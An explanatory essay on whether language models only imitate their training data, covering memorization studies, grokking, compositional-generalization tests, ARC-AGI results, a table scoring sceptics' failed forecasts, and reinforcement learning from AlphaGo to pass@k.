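To measure how much a model can store in total, Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings, which have no pattern, so a model can predict them only by storing them. They kept adding data until the models could store no more, which happened at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Recording each parameter with twice as many digits raised the average only from 3.51 bits to 3.83.

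Other methods give different figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter for invented facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured 0.78 bits when models had to memorize random labels. The differences matter little here because modern training data far exceed any of these limits. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can hold about 29 billion bits, which is enough to record one yes-or-no answer for every 520 tokens, or roughly a page of text.

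A model of that size can memorize a few whole books but has to predict nearly everything else in some other way. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorized passages until they reached capacity. With more text, they memorized less of each passage and relied more on patterns that apply to many texts. Someone who believes that models only store their training data has to explain why they also predict unmemorized text so well.

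Another approach is to count how many short sequences of words in a model's output never occur in its training data. This requires models with public training data, such as OLMo and Pythia. In *Beyond Memorization*, Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked these models to write stories and lines of poetry and to solve practical puzzles with household objects. In the poetry, 57 per cent of the six-word sequences from the base model OLMo-7B were new, compared with 87 per cent from a version with further training. The figure for the reference lines supplied with the task was 46 per cent, perhaps because some of them were already on the internet. In the puzzle solutions, the share of new sequences was 75 per cent for the base model, 78 per cent for the further-trained version and 80 per cent for the reference solutions.

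By this measure the models copy about as much as the reference texts do. The measure is crude because the result depends on the length of the sequences. Hardly any sequences much shorter than these would be new, and almost all much longer ones would be. A new sequence can also be nonsense or express an old idea. Padmakumar and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the quality of the writing, and the base models scored lower than the reference texts on every task. The further-trained OLMo matched the references on poetry but scored well below them on the puzzles. These models were small even then, so their grades are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

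### A network that learned to add

In one case, researchers looked inside a network trained on modular addition and identified the rule it had learned. Modular addition is how people add hours on a clock, where ten o'clock plus five hours is three o'clock.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks on tables of this kind of arithmetic. They presented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. In one run, they gave a network half of the division table for a clock with 97 hours. Within 1,000 steps, it answered nearly all of these examples correctly. On the other half, it did little better than guessing until about step 100,000, then improved to nearly perfect by around step one million. Anyone who had stopped the experiment at step 50,000 would have concluded that the network could only memorize.

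Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, then worked out how such a network adds. Theirs used a clock with 113 hours, and they trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. After about 10,000 passes through these, it got nearly all the others right as well. Given two numbers a and b, it does the following:

1. It turns each number into an angle, as if marking it on a dial. For a, the angle is 2πka/113, where k is a fixed whole number.
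2. It adds the two angles, using the school formula cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and the matching one for sines.
3. For each possible answer c, it calculates cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113). This reaches its maximum of 1 only if c is correct.

With k = 1, the right answer would score 1 and the hour next to it would score 0.998, which are hard to tell apart. The network therefore adds up the scores from five dials, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A wrong answer may score well on one dial but scores badly on others.

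The best evidence for this account comes from removing parts of the network's calculation. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five dials, the network did no better than chance. When they instead removed everything else, it did slightly better than the intact network.

They also found that the network had been building the rule gradually while it still relied on stored answers. They had trained it with a common setting that penalizes large parameters, and accuracy on new sums rose sharply only after this penalty had eliminated the stored answers. Without such a penalty, their networks never showed this rise, although Power and colleagues had seen it in one trained for much longer.

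Nobody had programmed angles into the network, and the answers to 70 per cent of the sums were not in its training data. These facts contradict the instruction claim and the narrow sense of the knowledge claim, but not the distribution claim, because the new sums were drawn at random from the same table as the training sums. The network could not take a number above 112 as input, because it had no symbol for one.

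Later work found related methods elsewhere. Multiplication on a clock can be done by adding exponents. On a clock with 7 hours, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that networks multiply this way, although researchers had thought they used a messier method. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same late improvement and the same use of trigonometry in a network that gives its answers as pictures.

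Networks do not always find a rule, and the rule they find can vary. Power and colleagues also tried the operation x³ + xy² + y, but the networks only memorized, even when trained on 95 per cent of the table. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes in its survey of earlier work that changes in training settings led networks to different methods of addition. All of these networks are tiny and do a single task, and a large language model is much harder to analyse.

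### New combinations of familiar words

Researchers testing the distribution claim have to choose how the test cases will differ from the training data. Lake and Baroni (2017) did this in *Generalization without systematicity* with SCAN, a set of 20,910 simple commands. The network reads a command such as "jump thrice" and has to produce the actions "jump, jump, jump". Other commands combine walking, running, looking and turning with words like "twice", "left", "and" and "after".

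When Lake and Baroni held back a random fifth of the commands from training, their best network got 99.8 per cent of them right. When they trained networks on commands that need up to 22 actions and tested them on commands that need 24 to 48, the best network got 20.8 per cent right. In a third test, the training data included "jump" only by itself, but included every other verb in all its combinations. On new commands such as "jump twice" and "walk and jump", the best network got 1.2 per cent right.

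The third test was much easier when "turn left" was the command that the networks had seen only by itself. The best network got 90.3 per cent of the combinations with "turn left" right. The networks had often produced the action of turning left as part of other commands, such as "walk left", and so had seen how it fits into a sequence. Adding examples helped with "jump" too. After seeing 32 different combinations, the network got 88.4 per cent of the rest right.

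Lake and Baroni concluded that these networks could not extract systematic rules, and suggested remedies such as adding special memory or hand-written functions. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) replied that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalization.

Five years after SCAN, a general-purpose language model did the length test almost perfectly without any training on it. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on computer code as well as text. It got about 16 per cent of the commands right with ordinary worked examples, and 99.7 per cent when they had it split each long command into shorter ones and translate these in turn. Zhou and colleagues wrote 14 examples of translation, which together covered the meaning of every word, and 8 examples of how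 to split a command. They also let the model write "LOOK" * 2 for two looks, which kept its answers short. With this help, the model could apply SCAN's rules to commands far longer than any in its examples, but it didn't discover the rules itself.

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2025), Mirzadeh and colleagues altered school arithmetic word problems that language models could already solve. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy somewhat. Adding a sentence that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer lowered it by up to 65 per cent. A child who understood the original problem might also be misled by the extra sentence, but probably less often.

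### Reasoning in written steps

Since 2022, developers have improved language models by having them write out intermediate steps before answering, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, argued that these steps mostly imitate those in the training data.

Researchers trained small models from scratch so that they would know everything the models had seen. The models learned to change short strings of letters using two operations, one that replaces each letter with the letter 13 places further on in the alphabet and one that moves the first letter to the end. During training, a model saw three of the four ways to apply two operations in a row. On new strings with those combinations, it was right 100 per cent of the time. On the fourth combination, moving the first letter to the end twice, it was right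 0.01 per cent of the time, and it often wrote correct steps followed by a wrong answer. When the test included an operation the model had never seen, it got nothing right. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters.

Zhao and colleagues also found that the model soon learned the missing combination when they added examples of it amounting to about 0.015 per cent of the data. They take this as support for their view, since the model needed to see the combination first. But the result also weakens forecasts based on such failures, because a developer who notices the gap can fill it with very little data.

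A similar experiment the following year had a quite different result. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, used five operations, such as reversing or rotating a string of symbols. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on problems with three operations in a row, then tested it on problems with nine. The model solved 79 per cent of these when it wrote out its steps, while a version trained to answer directly solved 5 per cent.

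Writing helps because it splits a long, unfamiliar problem into short, familiar ones. After each step, the model writes down the current string and the remaining operations, so the next step looks like one from its training. When Liang and colleagues left out this record, accuracy on seven-step problems fell from 85 to 68 per cent. The distribution claim may therefore hold for single steps but not for whole problems.

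The model still did worse on longer problems, solving 99.3 per cent of those with three steps but only 79 per cent of those with nine. If it had been equally reliable throughout a nine-step problem, it would have solved about 98 per cent (0.993³). Training on a mixture of three-step and five-step problems raised the nine-step score to 90 per cent, while training on single steps alone gave only 22 per cent.

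The contrast with Zhao and colleagues' results probably has several causes. Their small models were trained on only two operations and three combinations, which did little to favor learning a general method. Pretraining on a large amount of text may also help, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Zhao and colleagues saw similar failures when they adapted two larger language models to their task.

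Other studies suggest that how far a model generalizes depends on the task, the training and the model itself. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025), written steps raised accuracy on an unfamiliar sorting task from 18 to 92 per cent, but on another task models failed with or without them. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves, for a simplified setting, that a model rewarded only for correct final answers can learn a method that works on problems of any length if its training includes enough easy ones. According to *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), some apparent failures to generalize come from stopping training too early, since performance on unfamiliar subjects fell and then recovered. In the same study, stronger models learned habits from a toy number game that carried over to other subjects, such as checking their work and going back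 after a mistake, while weaker models mainly learned to write more. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) tested small models on longer chains of reasoning than usual and found that a newer one, Qwen3-8B, did much better than its predecessors.

### The ARC-AGI tests

François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests so that memorization should not help. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to another grid. The rule changes from puzzle to puzzle. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, May 2025) reported that o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 3 per cent. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent, according to results from the test's organizers that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

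ARC-AGI-3 uses small games without instructions, so players have to find out by trial and error what their moves do and how to win. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the games and the leading models scored under 1 per cent. Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup, and Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent. Astra also scored 100 per cent with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, but only its 70.3 per cent is comparable with Fable's score. The gap of nearly 30 points between Astra's two results shows how much scores depend on how a tester connects a model to the games.

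By November, models had improved enough at new games to disprove any forecast, based on the March scores, that they would be unable to handle them for years. Stored answers can't explain the improvement, because models have to work out each puzzle or game afresh. But developers may have trained their models on thousands of similar puzzles and games, which would have made the kind of task familiar even though each rule was new.

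A model can also score well on a hard test and still get easy questions wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), by Kelly and colleagues at Google, contains 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that some model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then counted a question as solved only if a model got it right consistently, over repeated tries and close variants like those Mirzadeh and colleagues had made of arithmetic problems. By that standard, the five models averaged 86 per cent.

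Scores will always fall somewhat under such a rule. A system that makes random slips 3 per cent of the time will get five tries in a row right only 86 per cent of the time. However, 73 per cent of the mistakes here came from misreading images, and extra reasoning helped much less with those than with text. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary tests measure the best a model can do and don't show the worst. Which of these matters more to a forecaster depends on the task. A mathematician can use a model that finds a proof once in twenty tries, but nobody would let a model that succeeds so rarely read X-rays unsupervised.

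### Knowing what is new to a model

To say that a case is out-of-distribution, one needs to know what the training data contained and how to measure the difference. Zhao and colleagues use a standard measure, the total variation distance Δ. It is 0 if the training and test cases come from the same source, and 1 if the training source could never have produced any of the test cases. They prove that, with high probability,

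error on test cases ≤ error in training + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks with more data

where B is the largest error possible. If Δ is 1, the right-hand side is at least 2B, which is more than the largest possible error, so the theorem says nothing. Nine-step problems are at a distance of 1 from three-step problems, and the model that Liang and colleagues trained solved most of them. Problems in an alphabet that the model had never seen would also be at a distance of 1, and it would presumably solve none. The measure gives the same value for an easy kind of novelty and an impossible one.

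Nobody outside the company can calculate even this much for a commercial model, because the training data are secret, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. Outsiders also can't reliably find out what the data contain by questioning the model. Morris and colleagues trained hundreds of models to see when one can tell whether a particular text was in the training data. This became harder as the amount of data grew, and they predict that most modern language models were trained on too much data for the test to work on an average text. It still works for a text that a model can recite, such as *1984*.

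A text left out of the training data can also contain passages that the model has seen elsewhere. Cooper and colleagues tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model that had not been trained on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. It could still complete four short passages from the book, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama, which it had almost certainly learned from other sources. Models may also have seen SCAN during training, since its commands and answers had been on the internet for years before Zhou and colleagues used it. Their model scored 16 per cent with ordinary examples, which suggests that it had not memorized the answers. If a model had scored 99 per cent straight away, it would have been unclear whether it had memorized them.

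Researchers can avoid these problems by training a model from scratch, as Zhao and colleagues did, or by using one with published training data, such as OLMo. Either way, the model is usually much weaker than the ones people make forecasts about. With a commercial model, the safest test material is text written after its training data ended, but even a novel from 2025 opens with a copyright notice whose standard wording the model has memorized.

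## Predictions that language models would only imitate

Many of the best-known predictions about the limits of language models came before anyone had measured how much the models copy. The forecasters reasoned that a model trained to predict the next word could only imitate the people who wrote its training text.

### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, gave the most careful version of this argument. They distinguish the form of language, such as sounds or marks on a page, from its meaning, which they define as the relation between those forms and what a speaker intends to communicate. They argue that because text contains only form, a system that learns only from text cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets.

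"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) uses a story to argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus, which has never seen the islands and knows no English, taps the cable and uses its skill at statistics to learn to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself. Small talk goes well. When A describes a new catapult for coconuts, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did, and A takes this for a real opinion. Then a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus cannot help, because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

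The octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment has never perceived anything on land and has read only the messages of two people. Language models have never perceived anything on land either, but they have read far more, including survival manuals and accounts by people who met bears. Bender and Koller say that the amount of text is irrelevant to their point. That may be true of meaning as they define it, but the amount of text greatly affects whether A, the islander facing a bear, gets useful advice.

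*To Dissect an Octopus* points out that the octopus story illustrates the argument and is not a diagnostic test, so a chatbot that gives good advice about bears would not refute the argument. It is hard to say what evidence would. Bender and Koller discuss translation programs that learn from separate texts in two languages, without translated examples. They concede that if these programs became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they then suggest that accurate translation may not require understanding.

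Their appendix is easier to check. They put the bear question to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and it suggested punching the bear with a stick and running to the store. When they had it continue the words "Three plus five equals", it answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

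That forecast had failed before they presented the paper in July 2020. In May, OpenAI published results for GPT-3, which it had also trained only to predict text. GPT-3 got 77 per cent of two-digit additions right without any worked examples. With a few examples in the prompt, it got all the two-digit additions and 80 per cent of the three-digit ones right. OpenAI searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit problems and found only 17, so GPT-3 had not simply memorized the answers.

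Bender and Koller also imagined a model trained on all the Java programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They thought it would have no way to tell what a program does when it runs. They conceded that shared code includes tests, which give the right output for a particular input, but believed a developer would have to equip the model to interpret them. This turned out to be unnecessary. In 2024 Alex Gu and colleagues asked models for the outputs of 800 short functions in another language, Python. Code Llama, which Meta had trained to predict code and text, got 46 per cent right, and GPT-4 got 81 per cent right.

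### Parrots and blurry pictures

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" by probability, without reference to meaning. Most of the paper is about the cost of large models, prejudice in their training data, and the danger that people will mistake fluent text for the words of someone accountable for it. It contains few forecasts of what models will be unable to do. One footnote says that automatic captions may never be good enough to replace human ones, but it does not give parroting as the reason.

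Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, reads the definition of "stochastic parrot" line by line and takes it to mean roughly that these systems write fluently without informed intention or accountability. On that reading, a model could become extremely capable and still be a parrot. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an essay by a critic of the phrase, counts at least seven claims people make with it. One is that a model's apparent competence will collapse on unfamiliar cases, which experiments can test. Another is that only someone who can answer for a statement really reasons, which no experiment could refute. A critic of language models who loses the argument over the first claim can switch to the second without admitting it.

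Margaret Mitchell, one of the paper's four authors, explained her view of the phrase in March 2026. According to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, she applies it to language models, not to the AI systems that companies build around them. She writes that a model repeats smaller spans of text because they are probable continuations, though it is not designed to play back text verbatim. She also defends the phrase as a guard against assuming that anything that writes like a person must think like one. The essay accepts that this assumption is a danger but expresses doubt that the phrase was originally a warning against it.

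In *The New Yorker* in February 2023, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to "a blurry JPEG" of the web. A JPEG file makes a picture smaller by discarding detail, and the software that displays it fills the gaps with a plausible guess. Chiang thought chatbots invent facts for a similar reason. The comparison does not rule out understanding, since, as Chiang noted, the best way to compress a huge number of sums is to learn arithmetic. But he took GPT-3's mistakes with long numbers as a sign that it had not learned arithmetic.

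Chiang's one prediction was that OpenAI would try to keep text written by language models out of the training data for GPT-4. He compared training on such text to copying a blurry copy, which makes it blurrier. He suggested judging a model by whether its maker would train the next one on its output. OpenAI has not said what it did for GPT-4, but in 2024 Microsoft trained Phi-4 mostly on text that other models had written.

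### An object on a moving table

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a bolder forecast in a January 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He said that if someone puts an object on a table and pushes the table, the object will obviously move too. He believed that no text in the world explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" that learned only from text would never know it.

GPT-4 could answer such questions in March 2023. It had also learned from images, but later models that learned only from text can answer them too. LeCun was probably wrong about what people have written. Few writers mention that a cup moves with the table under it, but a model can work this out from the less ordinary cases that people do describe, such as crates on accelerating trucks in physics textbooks and the many explanations of how to pull a tablecloth out from under the plates.

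In March 2024 LeCun gave Fridman a mathematical argument, in the interview covered by *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*. Suppose that each token a model writes has a small chance *e* of taking it away from every correct answer. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If *e* is 0.1 per cent, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct 37 per cent of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens almost never. LeCun acknowledged that treating the errors as independent is a strong assumption. The formula also omits the possibility of recovering from a mistake. Since September 2024, companies have sold models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. This reasoning helps the models solve more problems, partly because they correct their mistakes along the way.

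A year later, LeCun argued that language models cannot make discoveries because they only retrieve and regurgitate, while discoveries require new questions, according to the summary of Big Technology Podcast's *Why Can't AI Make Its Own Discoveries?* (2025). Williams (2026) notes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Bernhard Riemann had posed that question in 1859, so LeCun could still say that models have not shown they can ask great questions.

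### A wall and a stubborn man

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of neural networks, published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in the magazine *Nautilus* in March 2022. He relied partly on the distribution claim, and also argued that making networks larger had not given them genuine comprehension. He suggested that returns from scale might already be diminishing, and wanted hybrid systems that combine networks with symbols and explicit rules.

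Progress did not slow down. Researchers measure it partly by how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate. Williams reports that this length has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. Marcus's title led readers to expect a slowdown, though he can fairly point out that the best systems now run programs and use other symbolic tools, which is close to the hybrid he asked for.

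A year after Marcus, Noam Chomsky wrote an essay on ChatGPT for *The New York Times* with the linguist Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull. They described such programs as statistical engines for matching patterns, whose predictions "will always be superficial and dubious". They wrote that the programs may well take "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John refuses to talk to anyone, because the programs cannot explain the rules of grammar. Readers tried the sentence and got the correct interpretation, that other people can't reason with John.

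The essay also said that these programs learn languages impossible for humans as easily as real ones. In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this by training small models on English and on distorted versions of it. Some versions had shuffled words, and others had a grammatical marker a fixed number of words after the verb. The models learned ordinary English better.

### Running out of text

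In October 2022, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that developers would probably use up the stock of high-quality text before 2026. In 2024 they revised the date to between 2026 and 2032 and put the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, 20 times the 15 trillion that Meta used to train one of its models that year. If training sets grow by a factor of 2.5 each year, they will be 20 times as large in a little over three years.

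The researchers said only that progress might slow unless developers found new sources of data or used existing data more efficiently. The stronger forecast, that progress must end when the text runs out, depends on the knowledge claim because it assumes that models can learn only from human writing. Ilya Sutskever said in December 2024 that pretraining as people knew it would end because there is only one internet, but he expected other methods to take over.

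Companies do not publish how much text they have left to train on. Williams cites an assessment by the evaluation group METR that, since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate, so any shortage of text has not yet stopped progress.

The table scores only these forecasts, not sceptical predictions made on other grounds. In November 2024, for example, the commentator Ed Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company". Luu reports in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* that Meta's revenue grew 22 per cent the next year. The table omits Zitron's claim because his argument was about business, not imitation.

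| Forecast | Reason given | What would count against it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and Koller, 2020: no pure language model can complete "Three plus five equals" | Text does not connect words to anything outside language | A text-only model that adds | Wrong by May 2020 |
| Bender and Koller, 2020: a model trained on code alone cannot tell what programs output | Code does not show how to run it | Correct outputs for new programs | Partly wrong by 2024, though the training data included tests |
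| LeCun, January 2022: a text-only model will never know that an object moves with its table | No text explains it | Correct answers | Wrong by 2023 |
| Marcus, March 2022: deep learning is near its limits | Networks fail on unfamiliar cases, and scale does not bring comprehension | Continued rapid progress | Wrong about progress, partly right about adding symbolic tools |
| Epoch AI, October 2022: good text will probably run out before 2026, which might slow progress | Models need ever more human text | No slowdown | No slowdown by November 2026; remaining text unknown |
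| Chiang, February 2023: OpenAI will keep model-written text out of GPT-4's training | Copies of copies get blurrier | OpenAI using such text | Unknown for GPT-4; Microsoft relied on such text in 2024 |
| Chomsky and others, March 2023: models may well misread the sentence about John | They match patterns and cannot explain grammar | The correct reading | Wrong the same month |
| LeCun, March 2024: long answers will almost always go wrong | Small errors accumulate | Better results from longer reasoning | Wrong by September 2024 |
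| LeCun, March 2025: language models cannot make discoveries | They only retrieve | A discovery | Wrong about answering open questions by 2026; undecided about asking them |

### What the critics got right

Chatbots still invent facts, partly for statistical reasons, as Chiang supposed. In 2025 Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, studied facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of obscure people. They proved that if a fifth of such facts appear only once in the training data, a base model will get at least about a fifth of them wrong. Further training can make a model more likely to answer "I don't know". On one set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini gave wrong answers to 75 per cent and a newer model to 26 per cent. The newer model gave no more correct answers, but it declined to answer about half the questions. By November 2025 the legal researcher Damien Charlotin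 had listed more than 500 court cases in which somebody had relied on material that AI had made up.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues warned in 2021 that models would repeat the prejudices in their training data. Douglas Guilbeault and colleagues found in 2025 that when ChatGPT wrote résumés, it made women younger and less experienced than men, and when it rated résumés, it preferred those of older men. Bender, Gebru and colleagues also warned that people could extract memorized text, and researchers have since recovered nearly a whole novel from a commercial model. Marcus's complaint about reliability is still partly valid, since the best models of November 2026 averaged only 86 per cent on easy questions when scored on whether they were consistently right.

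These were mostly warnings about how models would behave in use, and they proved much more accurate than the critics' forecasts of what models would never be able to do.

### From a failure to a limit

In several of the failed forecasts, the forecaster saw a model get something wrong and concluded that no model trained only to predict text would ever get it right. GPT-2 and GPT-3 were both trained this way, but only GPT-3 could add, so the training method cannot explain the difference. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than 200 times as many as the version of GPT-2 that Bender and Koller tested, and had learned from far more text.

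*Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022) describes how the economist Gary Smith reasoned in a similar way about GPT-3. Smith asked it four times whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes. Two of the answers were yes, one was no, and one was a question about whether he had a TV. Smith concluded that such algorithms "literally do not know what any of the words in the question mean". The answers show that GPT-3 was unreliable, but not how reliable its successors would be. There was already some evidence about that, because Marcus had published questions that GPT-2 got wrong, and a version of GPT-3 got between five and seven out of nine right.

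Lin describes the underlying mistake as confusing the goal of training with what the finished system can do. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* adds that the same argument would suggest that people can't reason, since evolution shaped human minds without aiming at reasoning.

Forecasters also misjudge what the training data contain. Bender told TIME that nobody can expect a system to "learn stuff that's not in its training data". This is true of a system with no other source of information, if "in its training data" includes everything that follows from the data. LeCun relied on the same principle, but his prediction was wrong because he thought the data contained no information about objects on tables.

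Critics can fairly reply that later systems differ from the ones they were writing about. Bender and Koller exempted systems that also learn from photographs, from signs of whether a conversation succeeded, or from text that people have labelled for meaning. Chatbots since ChatGPT have learned from people's ratings of their answers, which Salvaggio accepts as a way of grounding a model to a person outside it. Many can also search the web or run a program, which gives them information that was not in their training data.

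This reply works for the argument about meaning, but not for the forecast about "Three plus five equals", because GPT-3 could add without any of this extra training. It also doesn't work for the forecast about the moving table, because LeCun ruled out text-only models of any size. The reply makes the remaining forecasts less useful, because someone who wanted to know in 2020 what AI would soon do needed a forecast about the systems companies would build, and companies had no reason to stop at pure language models. In September 2019, three months before Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 about the bear, OpenAI published experiments on training GPT-2 with human ratings.

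## Learning by trial and checking

In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries various actions, and the training program adjusts it towards those that score well. When OpenAI trained GPT-2 this way in 2019, the scores were based on human ratings, so people had to read the model's answers. If a *verifier*, a procedure that checks whether an answer is right, can judge the answers instead, a system can practise on millions of problems that nobody has solved for it. A proof checker is a verifier, and so are the rules of a game, because they settle who has won.

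### The loop

For a language model, the loop that *ReSyn* (2026) describes goes like this:

1. The model receives a problem and writes several answers.
2. The verifier gives each answer a 1 if it is right and a 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training program changes the model's parameters to make the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.
4. The loop starts again with another problem.

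One popular method, GRPO, decides how strongly to reinforce an answer by comparing it with the other answers to the same problem:

strength = (mark − average mark) / standard deviation of the marks

If two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets +1.7 and each wrong one gets −0.6. If only one is right, it gets +2.6, so a rare success has a stronger effect than a common one.

To train a model by trial and checking, developers supply problems, a verifier and a starting model, but they don't have to supply worked answers. Suppose a model has to find a factor of 8,633 and guesses 83, 87 and 89. Division rules out the first two and confirms the third. If the training text never mentions 8,633, the model has learned something by guessing and checking that was not in the text. The input contained the factor only in the broad sense that it follows from the rules of arithmetic.

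A right-or-wrong mark carries at most one bit of information on average, and much less when the result is predictable. At a success rate of 1 per cent, the average is about 0.08 bits. Turing made a similar point about rewards and punishments in 1950 and concluded that a teacher would also need another channel for communicating with the machine. Language models have such a channel because they learn from text before they learn by trial and checking.

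### Go

Samuel's checkers program improved by playing against itself in the 1950s, but programs took much longer to play Go well. A Go player has around 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess. Strong players also often cannot explain why a position is good, so nobody could write a reliable formula for scoring one.

In July 1997, two months after Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might be a hundred years or more before a computer beat people at Go. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, reluctantly told *Wired* that it might take ten years. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016.

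These forecasts were wrong for different reasons. Coulom knew how fast programs were improving, and his forecast was off by about eight years, which is little evidence of a belief that machines only reproduce their inputs. The *Times* article explained that a Go program would need to recognize subtle patterns and use something like intuition. That was roughly right, but a wait of a hundred years makes most sense if programmers would have to work out that intuition themselves and write it into the program.

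In *Nature* in 2016, David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described how AlphaGo first learned to imitate people, using about 30 million positions from games between strong players on a Go server. The imitating network predicted the human move 57 per cent of the time. A copy of it then played against earlier versions of itself, scored only on whether it won, until it beat the original in more than 80 per cent of games. The team used games of self-play to train another network to estimate who would win from a given position. During a match, AlphaGo searched ahead through moves that the imitating network rated as likely and used the other network's estimates to help judge the resulting positions.

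Move 37 in the second game against Lee looked like a mistake to professional commentators, but it later proved important to AlphaGo's win. AlphaGo had put the chance that a human would play it at about 1 in 10,000. Sampling 10,000 moves from a perfect imitator of human players in that position would have had a 63 per cent chance of producing the move at least once, but would not have shown that it was good. AlphaGo judged the move using search and what it had learned from games against itself.

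AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, is a counterexample to the knowledge claim in its narrow sense. It used no human games. Its designers gave it the rules, the layout and symmetries of the board, and a method for searching and learning. It began with random moves, and after three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. It rediscovered standard sequences that people had developed over centuries, then shifted to some variations that were new to human players. It predicted human moves less accurately than a network trained on human games, but played much better.

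The distribution claim held up better. In 2022 Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman Go program that had also learned by self-play. Its games showed that KataGo often failed to detect when a large ring of its stones was about to be captured. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the technique and in 2023 won 14 of 15 games against a highly ranked copy of KataGo on an online Go server. Samuel's opponents had exploited his program in much the same way. A program that practises against itself mostly encounters positions that its own style of play leads to.

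### What pass@k measures

AlphaGo Zero could start from random moves because every game has a winner, so even badly played games gave it a result to learn from. A language model that wrote random words would almost never produce a correct proof. Developers therefore apply reinforcement learning to a model that has already learned from text. Researchers disagree about whether this gives the model new abilities or only makes its existing ones more reliable.

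They usually test this with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each try, and the tries are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time has about a 92 per cent chance (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶) of solving it at least once in 256 tries. If the starting model solves a problem once in 256 tries and the trained model solves it on its first try, training has probably made an existing ability more reliable.

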